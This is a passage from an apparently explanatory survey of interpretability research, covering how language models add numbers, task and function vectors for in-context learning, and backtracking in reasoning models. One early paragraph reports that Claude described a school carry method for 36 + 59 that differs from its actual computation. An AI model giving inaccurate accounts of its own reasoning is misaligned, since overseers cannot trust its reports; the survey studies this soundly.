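Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, as they had for the Dallas question. The graph contained two parallel paths. On the first, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. On the second, features for numbers ending in 6 and for numbers ending in 9 activated a feature for that combination, which in turn activated one for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

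In the second path, the feature for 6 and 9 is very like a memorised fact, because it acts as an entry in a table of one-digit sums. But the model can use this entry in many problems. The feature was also active in a list of academic citations, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal. The first volume came out in 1960, so the right answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

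When asked how it got 95, Claude said it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method taught in school. The graph for its answer showed the same two paths as before, not this sequence of steps. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add. This single example shows that a model's explanation can differ from its calculation, but not how often it does.

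### Rival accounts or different units

The narrow rules, the helix and the graph overlap considerably. "The sum ends in 5" can describe a neuron, a transcoder feature or an angle of 180 degrees on the circle with period 10. A neuron for sums from 90 to 99 and a feature for sums near 92 both give the sum's approximate size, as can the slowly changing parts of the helix. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found plain MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that track the last digit and the tens digit of a sum, as transcoder features do in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so transcoders didn't create these categories.

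Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested how neurons relate to the helix. They modelled the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as combinations of waves with the helix's periods. Replacing the real inputs with these approximations preserved about 75 percent of the performance. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features, but think they are only part of a mechanism that includes many other rules.

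The accounts make different predictions. If the rules are independent, there is no reason to expect the neurons for "ends in 5" and "ends in 6" to write to the same plane. If the model uses circles, neurons with the same period should write to the same plane, and changing the angle there should change the sum in any task that uses that plane.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions in Llama-3.1-8B. They identified 28 neurons in the MLP at layer 18, about 0.2 percent of that layer, that help with both ordinary addition and questions about months, weekdays and hours. The neurons fell into groups by period, and each wrote to the plane that matched its activation pattern. The researchers then used directions learned from ordinary sums to change the angles in the other tasks. For "four months after March", changing the encoded sum from 7 to 6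 should change the answer from July to June. The answers generally changed as predicted, but the researchers had to multiply the size of the circular components by ten, so these components may not control the answer on their own.

These results suggest that the narrow rules and the helix are two descriptions of one mechanism rather than competing explanations. A few neurons respond to simple patterns, and together they write positions on circles. However, the results cover only one layer of one model and don't explain all the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) also reports that models with similar periodic representations of numbers can differ in the structure they have learned for using them.

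The same experiments change the interpretation of the weekday and month circles. Feucht and colleagues found that, to find the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February, rather than moving halfway round a circle of twelve months. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from month questions into ordinary addition problems, the model output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 percent of the time, and it never output a month. Changing the circle found by Engels and colleagues at the input day or month does affect the answer, but the addition seems to use circles suited to ordinary decimal numbers.

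### Carrying and longer numbers

Most of these experiments use numbers short enough to be single tokens. A model that writes a longer answer digit by digit has a further problem, because it starts on the left while carries come from the right. For example, 248 + 351 is 599, but 248 + 352 is 600. Before writing the first digit, the model has to compute whether the units will produce a carry that passes through the tens.

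*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits, and noted that carries are a key reason such circuits can't always work independently. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposed that models look only one digit ahead. In the example, the tens add up to 9, so looking one digit ahead isn't enough to tell whether there will be a carry. With three numbers, a carry can be 2, so tens that add up to 8, 9, 18 or 19 are ambiguous.

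Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a more gradual account, based on Qwen3-4B's answers to 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They define the *carry potential* of a position as

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits one place to the right, r₂ the sum two places to the right, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the correct carry. For the first digit of 248 + 351, Φ is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, so the carry is 0. For 248 + 352, it is 0.9 + 0.10 = 1.00, so the carry is 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this quantity with some noise and then rounds it. An error of 0.01 could then make the first digit wrong by one. Because digits further to the right change Φ so little, noise could also make a model look as if it considers only the next digit.

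The model's errors clustered where Φ was close to a whole number, as this account predicts. When the model wrote a wrong digit, probes on its final layer could often still recover the right one. This doesn't prove that the model itself uses Φ, but checking the model's digits against the decoded information corrected many mistakes.

Larger models make similar errors. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that the accuracy of every frontier model tested fell as the numbers grew longer. Most mistakes came from misaligning the numbers or getting a carry wrong when the digits added up to 9 or 10. Together, these made up 87.9 percent of errors in Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 percent in GPT-5 and 92.4 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The carry errors were largely consistent with each borderline carry having the same independent chance of going wrong. If that chance were 5 percent, a sum with ten borderline carries would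 be right only about 60 percent of the time, even with no other mistakes.

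## Learning a task from examples in the prompt

In "36 + 59 =", the plus sign specifies the procedure. A prompt can also give examples of a procedure without stating it. After "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a language model will usually continue with "slow", so it must have inferred that the rule is to give the opposite. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. The model's weights don't change, so whatever it has inferred about the rule must be in its activations.

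### One vector in place of the examples

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the model compresses the examples into a single vector and then applies that vector to the query:

θ = A(S), answer = f(x; θ)

Here S is the set of examples, x is the query, and θ is the *task vector*. A stands for the layers that compute θ, and f for the later layers that use it. An ordinary run doesn't separate computing θ from using it, because the state at the last token may already contain information about the query, and the later layers can still attend to the examples.

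The researchers therefore used two runs. In the first, they followed the examples with an unrelated query, as in "hot: cold, big: small, wet:", and saved the residual stream at the final colon in a middle layer. (Their own prompts used an arrow instead of a colon.) In the second run, the prompt was only "fast:", and they overwrote the state at the colon with the saved one. If the model answers "slow", the rule must have come from the saved state, because the prompt contains no examples. The saved state can't have supplied the answer itself, because the model computed that state for "wet".

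The experiment covered 18 tasks, such as translation, plurals and capital cities, and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The patched models kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy they had with ordinary examples. With neither examples nor a patch, accuracy was 10 to 20 percent.

The result shows that the vector is enough for a model to do the task, but a model might still rely on the examples when it has them. To test this, Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples of one task and patched in the vector for another. When the examples showed verbs being changed to the past tense and the vector came from a task that adds "-ing", the model gave the "-ing" form 95 percent of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it did the vector's task 77 and 78 percent of the time.

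### Building the vector from attention heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the components that write this information. Only attention moves information from the examples to the last token, so they tested attention heads, in five steps:

1. They ran the model on many prompts for one task and averaged each head's output at the last token.
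2. They scrambled the prompts by pairing each input with a random output, so that the examples no longer followed a rule.
3. In a scrambled run, they replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
4. They averaged these effects over many prompts and tasks and kept the heads with the largest.
5. For each task, they added up the average outputs of those heads.

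The sum is the *function vector* for task t:

v(t) = ā₁(t) + ā₂(t) + … + āₙ(t)

where āᵢ(t) is the average output of the i-th chosen head on that task. The heads are the same for every task, and only their averages differ. Todd and colleagues used 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, 50 in GPT-NeoX and 100 of the 5,120 in the largest Llama 2 model.

They then added the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the network (layers 9, 15 and 26 respectively). The table gives average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capital cities, capital letters, French translation, past tenses and plurals.

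| Model | Scrambled examples | With the vector added | No examples | With the vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The test included only queries that the model answers correctly after ten proper examples, so the vector restores a little over half of GPT-J's ability when the prompt contains no examples. Scores with scrambled examples are high partly because the model can still guess some of the tasks. For instance, a scrambled list of countries and capitals still shows that the answers should be capitals. On 34 further tasks without examples, accuracy with the vector was lower, at 46.1 percent in GPT-J and 74.2 percent in Llama 2 70B.

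The search for heads is a form of activation patching, much like causal tracing. The outputs of the heads it finds add up to a direction in the residual stream, which the experimenter uses for steering, as in representation engineering. Selecting heads also made the direction more effective. When the researchers averaged GPT-J's whole residual stream at the last token and added that average instead, accuracy without examples was only 9.5 percent. Hendel and colleagues did much better with a whole state, but they replaced the existing state instead of adding to it, and they chose the best layer for each model.

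The vector also works in text that isn't formatted as a list of examples. GPT-J completed 'The word "x", means' with the opposite of x in 1.5 percent of cases, and in 55.2 percent after the researchers added the antonym vector. When they added the vector for translating into French, it completed 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours".

### Choosing a task and carrying it out

The function vector seems to specify the task, and the rest of the network carries it out. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that later layers need to process it. Antonyms give an algebraic reason to think so too. If adding v turned the vector for any word directly into the vector for its opposite, then hot + v = cold and cold + v = hot. Adding these equations gives 2v = 0, so v would have to be zero. The antonym vector must therefore trigger a computation that treats "hot"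 and "cold" differently.

Similarly, the same capital-city vector produces "Paris" after "France" and "Tokyo" after "Japan", so the network has to supply the capitals and the vector doesn't need to contain them.

A task can also have parts that the vector represents separately. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model could copy the first country, copy the last one, or give the capital of either. Todd and colleagues built a vector for the last of these tasks from the vectors for the other three:

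last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

The subtraction should remove "first" and "copy", leaving "last" and "capital". For GPT-J, the table compares this sum with a prompt containing ten examples and with a function vector computed from examples of the combined task.

| Task, applied to the last item | Ten examples | Its own function vector | Vector built by addition |
|---|---|---|---|
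| Capital city | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capital letter | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |

For capital cities, the sum works better than examples in the prompt. This is good evidence that selecting a word and transforming it are partly separate in the vector. But the sum almost never works for antonyms or translation, both of which GPT-J can do to some extent from examples.

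Reading the vectors out as words gives a less complete picture. Hendel and colleagues used the model's final step to convert their vectors into tokens. The top tokens for French-to-English translation included "English", and those for finding the previous letter included "alphabet" and "preceding", but most of the others looked random. Todd and colleagues found plural nouns such as "cards" and "helmets" for the plural task, words such as "negate" and "counterpart" for antonyms, and nonsense for French translation.

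To test whether a function vector's effect comes only from the words it makes more likely, researchers trained new vectors to produce the same top 100 tokens. With these vectors, accuracy on prompts without examples fell from 48.2 to 4.8 percent for antonyms and from 83.2 to 58.1 percent for capitals. Matching the whole vocabulary recovered most of the antonym vector's effect but left capitals at 29.0 percent. A function vector therefore contains something besides a list of likely answers. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) also reports that function vectors can steer a model towards tasks that don't show up when the vectors are decoded into words. The same kind of decoding missed some intermediate steps in two-hop questions.

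### Function-vector heads and induction heads

An earlier explanation of in-context learning relied on *induction heads*. When a token occurs a second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. In a text that has already mentioned Marie Curie, for example, it makes "Curie" more likely after the next "Marie". Copying alone can't produce "slow", which doesn't appear in the prompt.

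In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention in repeated sequences of random tokens, and a function-vector score, based on the patching experiment. In seven models, no head was in the top 2 percent on both scores. In the other five, the two top groups overlapped by 5 to 15 percent. The scores were still related, since in most models the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

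Some induction heads also act as function-vector heads, so experiments that remove induction heads can be misleading. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy on in-context tasks about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads caused a large drop. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

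The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers selected them for their effect on in-context tasks but selected induction heads for how they attend to random text. The researchers reduced this bias by using different tasks for selection and the final test.

Much of the disagreement with earlier studies comes from differing definitions of in-context learning. Those studies measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In most of the larger models, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did. Models may therefore use different components to predict later text from earlier text and to infer a rule from a few examples.

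In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers saw no heads change in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism from which the function-vector mechanism develops, but they didn't block induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads would still form. Accuracy on in-context tasks began to rise when induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads did, so induction may contribute more at that stage.

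### Features that detect and execute a task

The function vector is a sum, and an SAE might show what it consists of. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, mainly with Gemma-1 2B, using task vectors averaged from the residual stream at the arrow in each example. When they passed such a vector through the SAE, more than ten features activated on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the reconstruction steered the model less well than the original vector. One reason is that the SAE was trained on single activations, whereas a task vector is an average of many.

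The researchers therefore adjusted the feature strengths directly. They kept the usual sparsity penalty but replaced the reconstruction loss with the steered model's loss on prompts without examples. In tests on several models, this removed 50 to 80 percent of the active features while preserving the vector's effect.

The researchers found two kinds of feature. *Task-execution features*, which worked best at layer 12, are active just before the model has to produce an answer. In prompts made of examples, 89.8 percent of their total activation was on the arrows. *Task-detection features*, which worked best at layer 11, are active where an example has just completed the task, and 96.8 percent of their activation was on the example outputs. Removing the detection features made the matching execution features much weaker in most tasks. The link was unusually weak for two tasks, matching people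 with their professions and turning verbs into "-ing" forms.

The adjustment selects features for their effect on the task, so steering successfully with them is not an independent test. Their activity in ordinary text is more informative because it played no part in the selection. In the phrase "hot and cold", the antonym feature is active at "and", just before the opposite appears. Such activity may also explain why function vectors work in ordinary sentences.

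The features are consistent with the patching results. In GPT-J, the heads that make up the function vector attend mostly to the outputs of the examples, which is where the detection features are active in Gemma. A task depends on more than one feature. All the translation-to-English tasks shared one execution feature, and the model needed another to specify the language. The researchers needed about 500 combinations of feature and token type to reach an average score of 0.6, where 0 is performance with every feature removed and 1 is normal performance. They searched only layers 10–17 of 18, so they may have missed earlier parts of the mechanism.

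### Tasks that one vector doesn't capture

Most of these tasks have short answers and a rule that is easy to state. Hendel and colleagues used only single-token answers and acknowledged that complex tasks might need more than one vector. Function vectors don't always work even for simple tasks. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that they did not work without examples in Gemma 3 models in its experiments. It also found that effective function vectors came mainly from the colons before the answers.

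*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. According to *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), earlier theoretical work proved that adding such a vector can only produce a *rank-one* predictor, a linear map that sends every input to some multiple of the same output vector. Such a map can't capture a new rule that pairs several inputs with unrelated outputs. A pretrained model could avoid this limit on familiar tasks such as antonyms, because the vector only has to select a rule that the weights already contain.

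Xiong and colleagues also show what a fixed vector leaves out. For a single attention head, they derive

u = w u′ + b

where u is the head's output with examples in the prompt and u′ is its output when it can't attend to them. The number w is the share of attention that the head gives to tokens outside the examples, and b is what it copies from the examples. The equation is exact for each input. It follows from the fact that attention weights add up to one, so attention to the examples reduces the contribution of everything else.

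Suppose that w is 0.25, b is (0, 3), and two queries give u′ values of (2, 0) and (−2, 0).

| Output without examples | Output with examples | Output after adding b alone |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0.5, 3) | (2, 3) |
| (−2, 0) | (−0.5, 3) | (−2, 3) |

Adding b alone makes the first coordinate too high for one query and too low for the other, so no single vector can correct both. Xiong and colleagues instead averaged w and b over several inputs and applied both to new prompts, a method they call a *task operator*. They compared it with four earlier methods, including task vectors and function vectors, on four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models and eight tasks. Three of the tasks were sets of mathematics or science problems that require written-out reasoning. The operator did best in nearly every combination of model and task, except where examples hardly helped or made the model worse. Task vectors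 recovered much of the benefit of examples on simple tasks such as translation and capitalisation, but fixed vectors failed when the answer required several steps of reasoning about the input.

The improved method is less compact because its operator acts on every layer and on positions throughout the prompt, with a further average for the words the model writes. Tests that disabled one layer and position at a time showed that only a few sites mattered much for each task, and that these sites differed between tasks. This helps explain why a vector from one fixed place fails on some tasks.

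*CoT Vectors* (2025) extended task vectors to step-by-step reasoning. Trained vectors improved performance more, and more reliably, than vectors extracted from activations. However, performance varied across the middle layers, and the paper suggests that one vector may not cover the variety of problems within a task. As with DAS, training can find a direction that works even if the model doesn't normally use it.

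### Where the model learned its procedures

Experiments on activations can show where a model represents a task while it processes a prompt, but not which training texts it learned the procedure from. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) studied the role of training texts in Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models. The study used *influence functions*, which estimate how the probability of an answer would have changed if training had given one document slightly more weight.

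For each model, they ranked five million training documents by their influence on 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions asked for two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or the solution to an equation, and the models answered them step by step. Documents that influenced one slope question tended to influence other slope questions in a similar way, even though the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly showed no such correlation. Neither did most control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning, so similar wording is unlikely to be the main cause of the correlation.

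For the 7-billion-parameter model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 percent of factual questions but only 7.4 percent of reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30 percent and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, documents elsewhere in the sample contained answers to individual steps, but these documents had less influence. The most influential documents for slope questions often explained the method in mathematics or code. The top 100 included at least one such document for 16 of 20 questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one.

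Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply procedures learned from many documents instead of retrieving answers. But they examined only five million documents, a small part of the training data, and rare documents outside that sample could have had more influence. They think this is unlikely because the influential documents they found were clearly relevant. In the larger model, a few top documents accounted for a slightly greater share of the total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. This doesn't fit a simple contrast between broad procedures and narrow facts, although the difference may be noise.

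The method also covers only the MLP weights and treats attention as fixed. Function vectors come from attention heads, so the study can't show whether the same documents helped form those heads.

Changing the training data tests its effect more directly. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that training models on the output of simple algorithms improved their later training on language, code or mathematics. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), different kinds of procedural data improved different algorithmic abilities. Such data contains almost no facts about the world, so these gains are unlikely to come from memorised facts.

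## Backtracking in written-out reasoning

A function vector selects a task that the model completes in a single short answer. *Reasoning models*, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write out a long series of steps before answering. At each step, the model may continue, check an earlier result or try a different approach. Researchers call such a change of approach *backtracking*. For example, DeepSeek-R1 was given a riddle about what has cities but no houses, forests but no trees and rivers but no water. It considered a city without residential buildings, then wrote "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities", and eventually answered that it was a map.

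Developers usually make a reasoning model from a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and training strengthens the behavior that led to right answers. In distillation, the model learns to imitate reasoning written by another model. Researchers can therefore look for backtracking in the reasoning model and check how much of it the base model already had.

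### Directions for doubt and backtracking

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) studied three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models worked on 500 tasks, and GPT-4o labelled each part of their reasoning with a category such as deduction, added knowledge, uncertainty or backtracking. For each label, the researchers took the mean activation over the parts with that label, including the token just before each part, and subtracted the mean over the whole dataset.

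The calculation gives one candidate direction per layer. To choose among them, the researchers used attribution patching to estimate how much adding each direction would change the next-token probabilities. The effect peaked in the middle layers. For backtracking, they chose layer 12 of 32 in the 8-billion-parameter model and layer 29 of 48 in the largest. They ignored strong effects in the earliest layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, where the directions closely resembled the vectors of individual tokens.

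On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking direction made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The uncertainty direction had a similar effect on expressions of doubt. The two directions overlapped moderately, which makes sense if a model often expresses doubt before it changes its approach.

These results support causal localisation of a tendency to backtrack. However, the experiment measured how much of the text had each label, not whether the extra backtracking corrected any mistakes. GPT-4o also sometimes mislabelled the text.

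### A base-model direction that only the reasoning model uses

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, examined the 8-billion-parameter model more closely. They computed directions from tokens at various distances before the backtracking began. The best ones came from 8 to 13 tokens earlier, usually near the start of the previous sentence. In the riddle, that would be the sentence about residential buildings. The state that leads to backtracking therefore seems to be present before the model writes a word such as "Wait".

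The researchers then ran the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same reasoning texts and computed a direction from its activations at layer 10. The two models' directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When the researchers added the base model's direction to the reasoning model, the reasoning model wrote "wait" and "hmm" about as often as it did with its own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

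The base model thus represents something in these texts that precedes backtracking, but only the reasoning model backtracks in response. Ward and colleagues conclude that training repurposed an existing representation, though they don't know what it represents. It isn't simply the word "Wait", because the base model's direction did not promote "wait" or "but" when converted into tokens. Directions from later layers did promote those words but were less effective for steering.

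However, the direction was a poor detector of backtracking. It was present in much of the text, including places with no backtracking, and was sometimes absent where the model did backtrack. It also had no effect at low strengths. The researchers suspect that it is one of several signals that together trigger the behaviour. Random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, so some of the direction's effect could come from disturbing the model, although the direction had a much larger effect than noise.

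Most of these measurements identify backtracking by counting words. When the researchers checked by hand, about 83 percent of the sentences identified this way were real backtracking. The result also comes from one pair of models.

### What training adds to the base model

If a base model can already carry out steps such as checking a result, reasoning training may mainly teach it when to use them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by building a hybrid of the two models:

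1. They trained a small SAE on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. Its dictionary had only 5 to 15 features, each meant to represent a kind of reasoning step.
2. For each kind of step, they trained a vector to add to the base model. The training made the base model more likely to predict the reasoning model's next token in places where the two disagreed. A small extra network set the strength.
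3. To answer a new question, they ran both models on the text so far. If the models predicted the same next token, the hybrid wrote it. If not, the reasoning model's most active SAE feature determined which vector to add to the base model, which then supplied the token.

The researchers measured how much of the difference in accuracy the hybrid made up:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

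The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. ORZ stands for Open-Reasoner-Zero, a family of models trained only with reinforcement learning.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model alone | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
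| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, recovery averaged about 76 percent for the four ORZ models. Venhoff and colleagues report 11 percent for distillation, which fits their results only if the average includes QwQ. The four purely distilled models average between 8 and 9 percent. The hybrids steered a larger share of tokens for the distilled models (12 to 24 percent) than for the ORZ models (5 to 12 percent), so less steering doesn't explain the distilled models' lower recovery.

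Control experiments with ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B suggest that the particular vectors matter. The full method recovered about 77 percent of the gap on two benchmarks. Choosing a vector at random from the trained set reduced this to 20 to 28 percent, and replacing the vectors with random directions of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation adds new kinds of step. But the hybrid relies on the reasoning model to identify every token at which the base model would have done something different, and this may be a large part of the skill. The vectors were also optimised to reproduce the reasoning model's outputs, so, as with DAS, they may not match a mechanism the base model normally uses. The researchers acknowledge that low recovery for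 the distilled models could reflect a failure to find the right vectors.

For the pair of models that Ward and colleagues studied, recovery was between −5.5 and 1.2 percent, depending on the benchmark. This is compatible with their claim that the base model already had a representation connected with backtracking. They found that representation in the base model, but not the behaviour, so distillation could have built a new mechanism that takes the existing representation as its input.

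### Reasoning features and ordinary words

SAEs can also be used to look for such representations. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin and colleagues (2025) identified reasoning features by finding those that respond selectively to a set of words associated with reasoning. Other researchers choose features that are much more active in written-out reasoning than in other text. Either method could select a feature that detects only the style of such text, because reasoning models write "Wait", "Let me" and "First, I need to" far more often than most people do.

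Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this possibility in 22 configurations of model, layer, dataset and selection rule. In most configurations, they chose the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary web text. For each feature, they inserted a few of the words that most activate it, typically three, into ordinary 64-token passages and measured the change in the feature's activity. They expressed this change as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

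The table shows the percentage of candidate features, selected using mathematical reasoning texts, that had each size of effect. The SAE for R1-Distill-Llama-8B comes from Galichin and colleagues.

| Model and layer | Large | Medium | Small | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
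| Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 8 | 9 | 29 | 54 |

In the 14 main configurations, between 45 and 90 percent of features responded at least slightly to the inserted words. The share fell to 43 percent in some tests on Gemma 2 and exceeded 90 percent with two other selection rules. These totals count only the most effective of eight ways of inserting the words. The share with a large effect ranged from 23 to 66 percent in the main configurations.

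For the features that hardly responded, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each one detects and write two kinds of counterexample: texts without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. The researchers ran each text through the model to check. One feature was active when the model read about solving problems in separate parts. It was also active for instructions to iron a shirt by pressing "the collars separately", but not for a paraphrase about working out the time between half past ten and noon by adding the minutes up to eleven to the hour that follows. All 248 features tested this way in the main configurations failed.

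Some of the counterexamples are less convincing than others. Ironing a shirt in a sensible order takes a plan, so a feature for planning could reasonably be active there. Some paraphrases removed the reasoning along with the words. One replaced a writer's account of how they had thought about recent AI research with a description of the trends. The search can also try ten rounds of counterexamples, which is a severe test that many useful features of other kinds might fail.

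Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with its three top-ranked features. None improved accuracy on competition mathematics or on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. One left the mathematics score unchanged and slightly lowered the GPQA score, but another reduced the GPQA score from 37.9 to 13.6 percent. They added each feature at twice its highest normal activation, so the strength of the steering could have caused the damage. The experiment gives no evidence that these features help the model reason, but they tested only three features, at one strength.

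The tests covered single features from large dictionaries, so they don't apply directly to the SAEs in the hybrid experiments, which have 5 to 15 features and describe whole sentences. Across five training runs of one of these SAEs, 93 percent of the features matched on average, but consistent features can still reflect writing style. The drop in accuracy when the researchers chose the steering vector at random is better evidence that the features matter.

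### Why sparsity may favour the words

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might keep a verbal cue and lose the reasoning that accompanies it. They write an activation during reasoning as

h = av + bg

where v is a fixed direction for the cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The random vector g represents everything that differs between one piece of reasoning and another. It varies equally in n directions perpendicular to v and to one another. Its average squared length is 1, so the varied component bg has an average squared length, or *energy*, of b².

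Suppose that the SAE's dictionary already contains all these directions. With the usual sparsity penalty λ, the best code moves every coordinate towards zero by λ/2 and sets to zero any coordinate smaller than that. The cue is one large coordinate, so it loses little. The varied component consists of many small coordinates, most of which can disappear. The researchers prove that the share of its energy that survives is at most

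√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

For λ/b = 0.2, u is 1 when n = 100 and 3 when n = 900. In the table, b is 1, so the cut-off λ/2 is 0.1.

| Number of dimensions | Standard deviation of each coordinate | Upper bound on surviving energy | Exact value in this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 48% | 15% |
| 900 | 0.033 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

With 900 dimensions, a coordinate is kept only if it is more than three standard deviations from zero. A cue with a strength of 1 would still have a strength of 0.9 afterward, keeping 81 percent of its energy. Top-k SAEs have a similar limitation. If ten features can be active and 900 dimensions vary, the SAE keeps at most about 19 percent of the energy in those dimensions.

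The theorem assumes a perfect dictionary of perpendicular directions and random variation spread evenly among them. It also describes the best possible code for that dictionary, not what a real SAE learns in training. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments rather than a full account of SAEs.

A stronger reply in defense of reasoning features is that, in this model, different pieces of reasoning have only the cue in common. If checking a result also had a fixed direction of its own, the SAE would preserve it as easily as the word "wait". The theorem explains why an SAE would preserve the cue rather than the reasoning if reasoning has no such direction, but it doesn't show that reasoning has none. The direction found by Ward and colleagues is a possible counterexample, since it comes from tokens before the "Wait" and doesn't promote that word. It could still reflect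 other habits of wording in the preceding sentence.

### Removing and rewriting whole steps

Causal tracing is hard to use for finding the computation behind a change of approach because it was designed for one forward pass. A reasoning model runs a new pass for every token and reads its own earlier output each time. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning by a 14-billion-parameter distilled model that averaged 4,208 tokens per answer. The model has 48 layers, so tracing an average answer would mean restoring about 200,000 residual-stream states one by one.

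A more basic difficulty is also that later tokens depend on the text already written. If an experimenter restores a state but keeps that text fixed, later tokens can still attend to any mistake in it. If the model instead continues freely, one changed word can alter everything after it, and the two runs soon have no matching tokens to copy activations between. The model also chooses words partly at random, so it may give different answers to the same question.

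Bogdan and colleagues therefore intervened on sentences. They took ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it, and kept those continuations from before it that began with a sentence of different meaning. They then compared the final answers using

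importance = Σ P(answer without the sentence) · ln[P(answer without) / P(answer with)]

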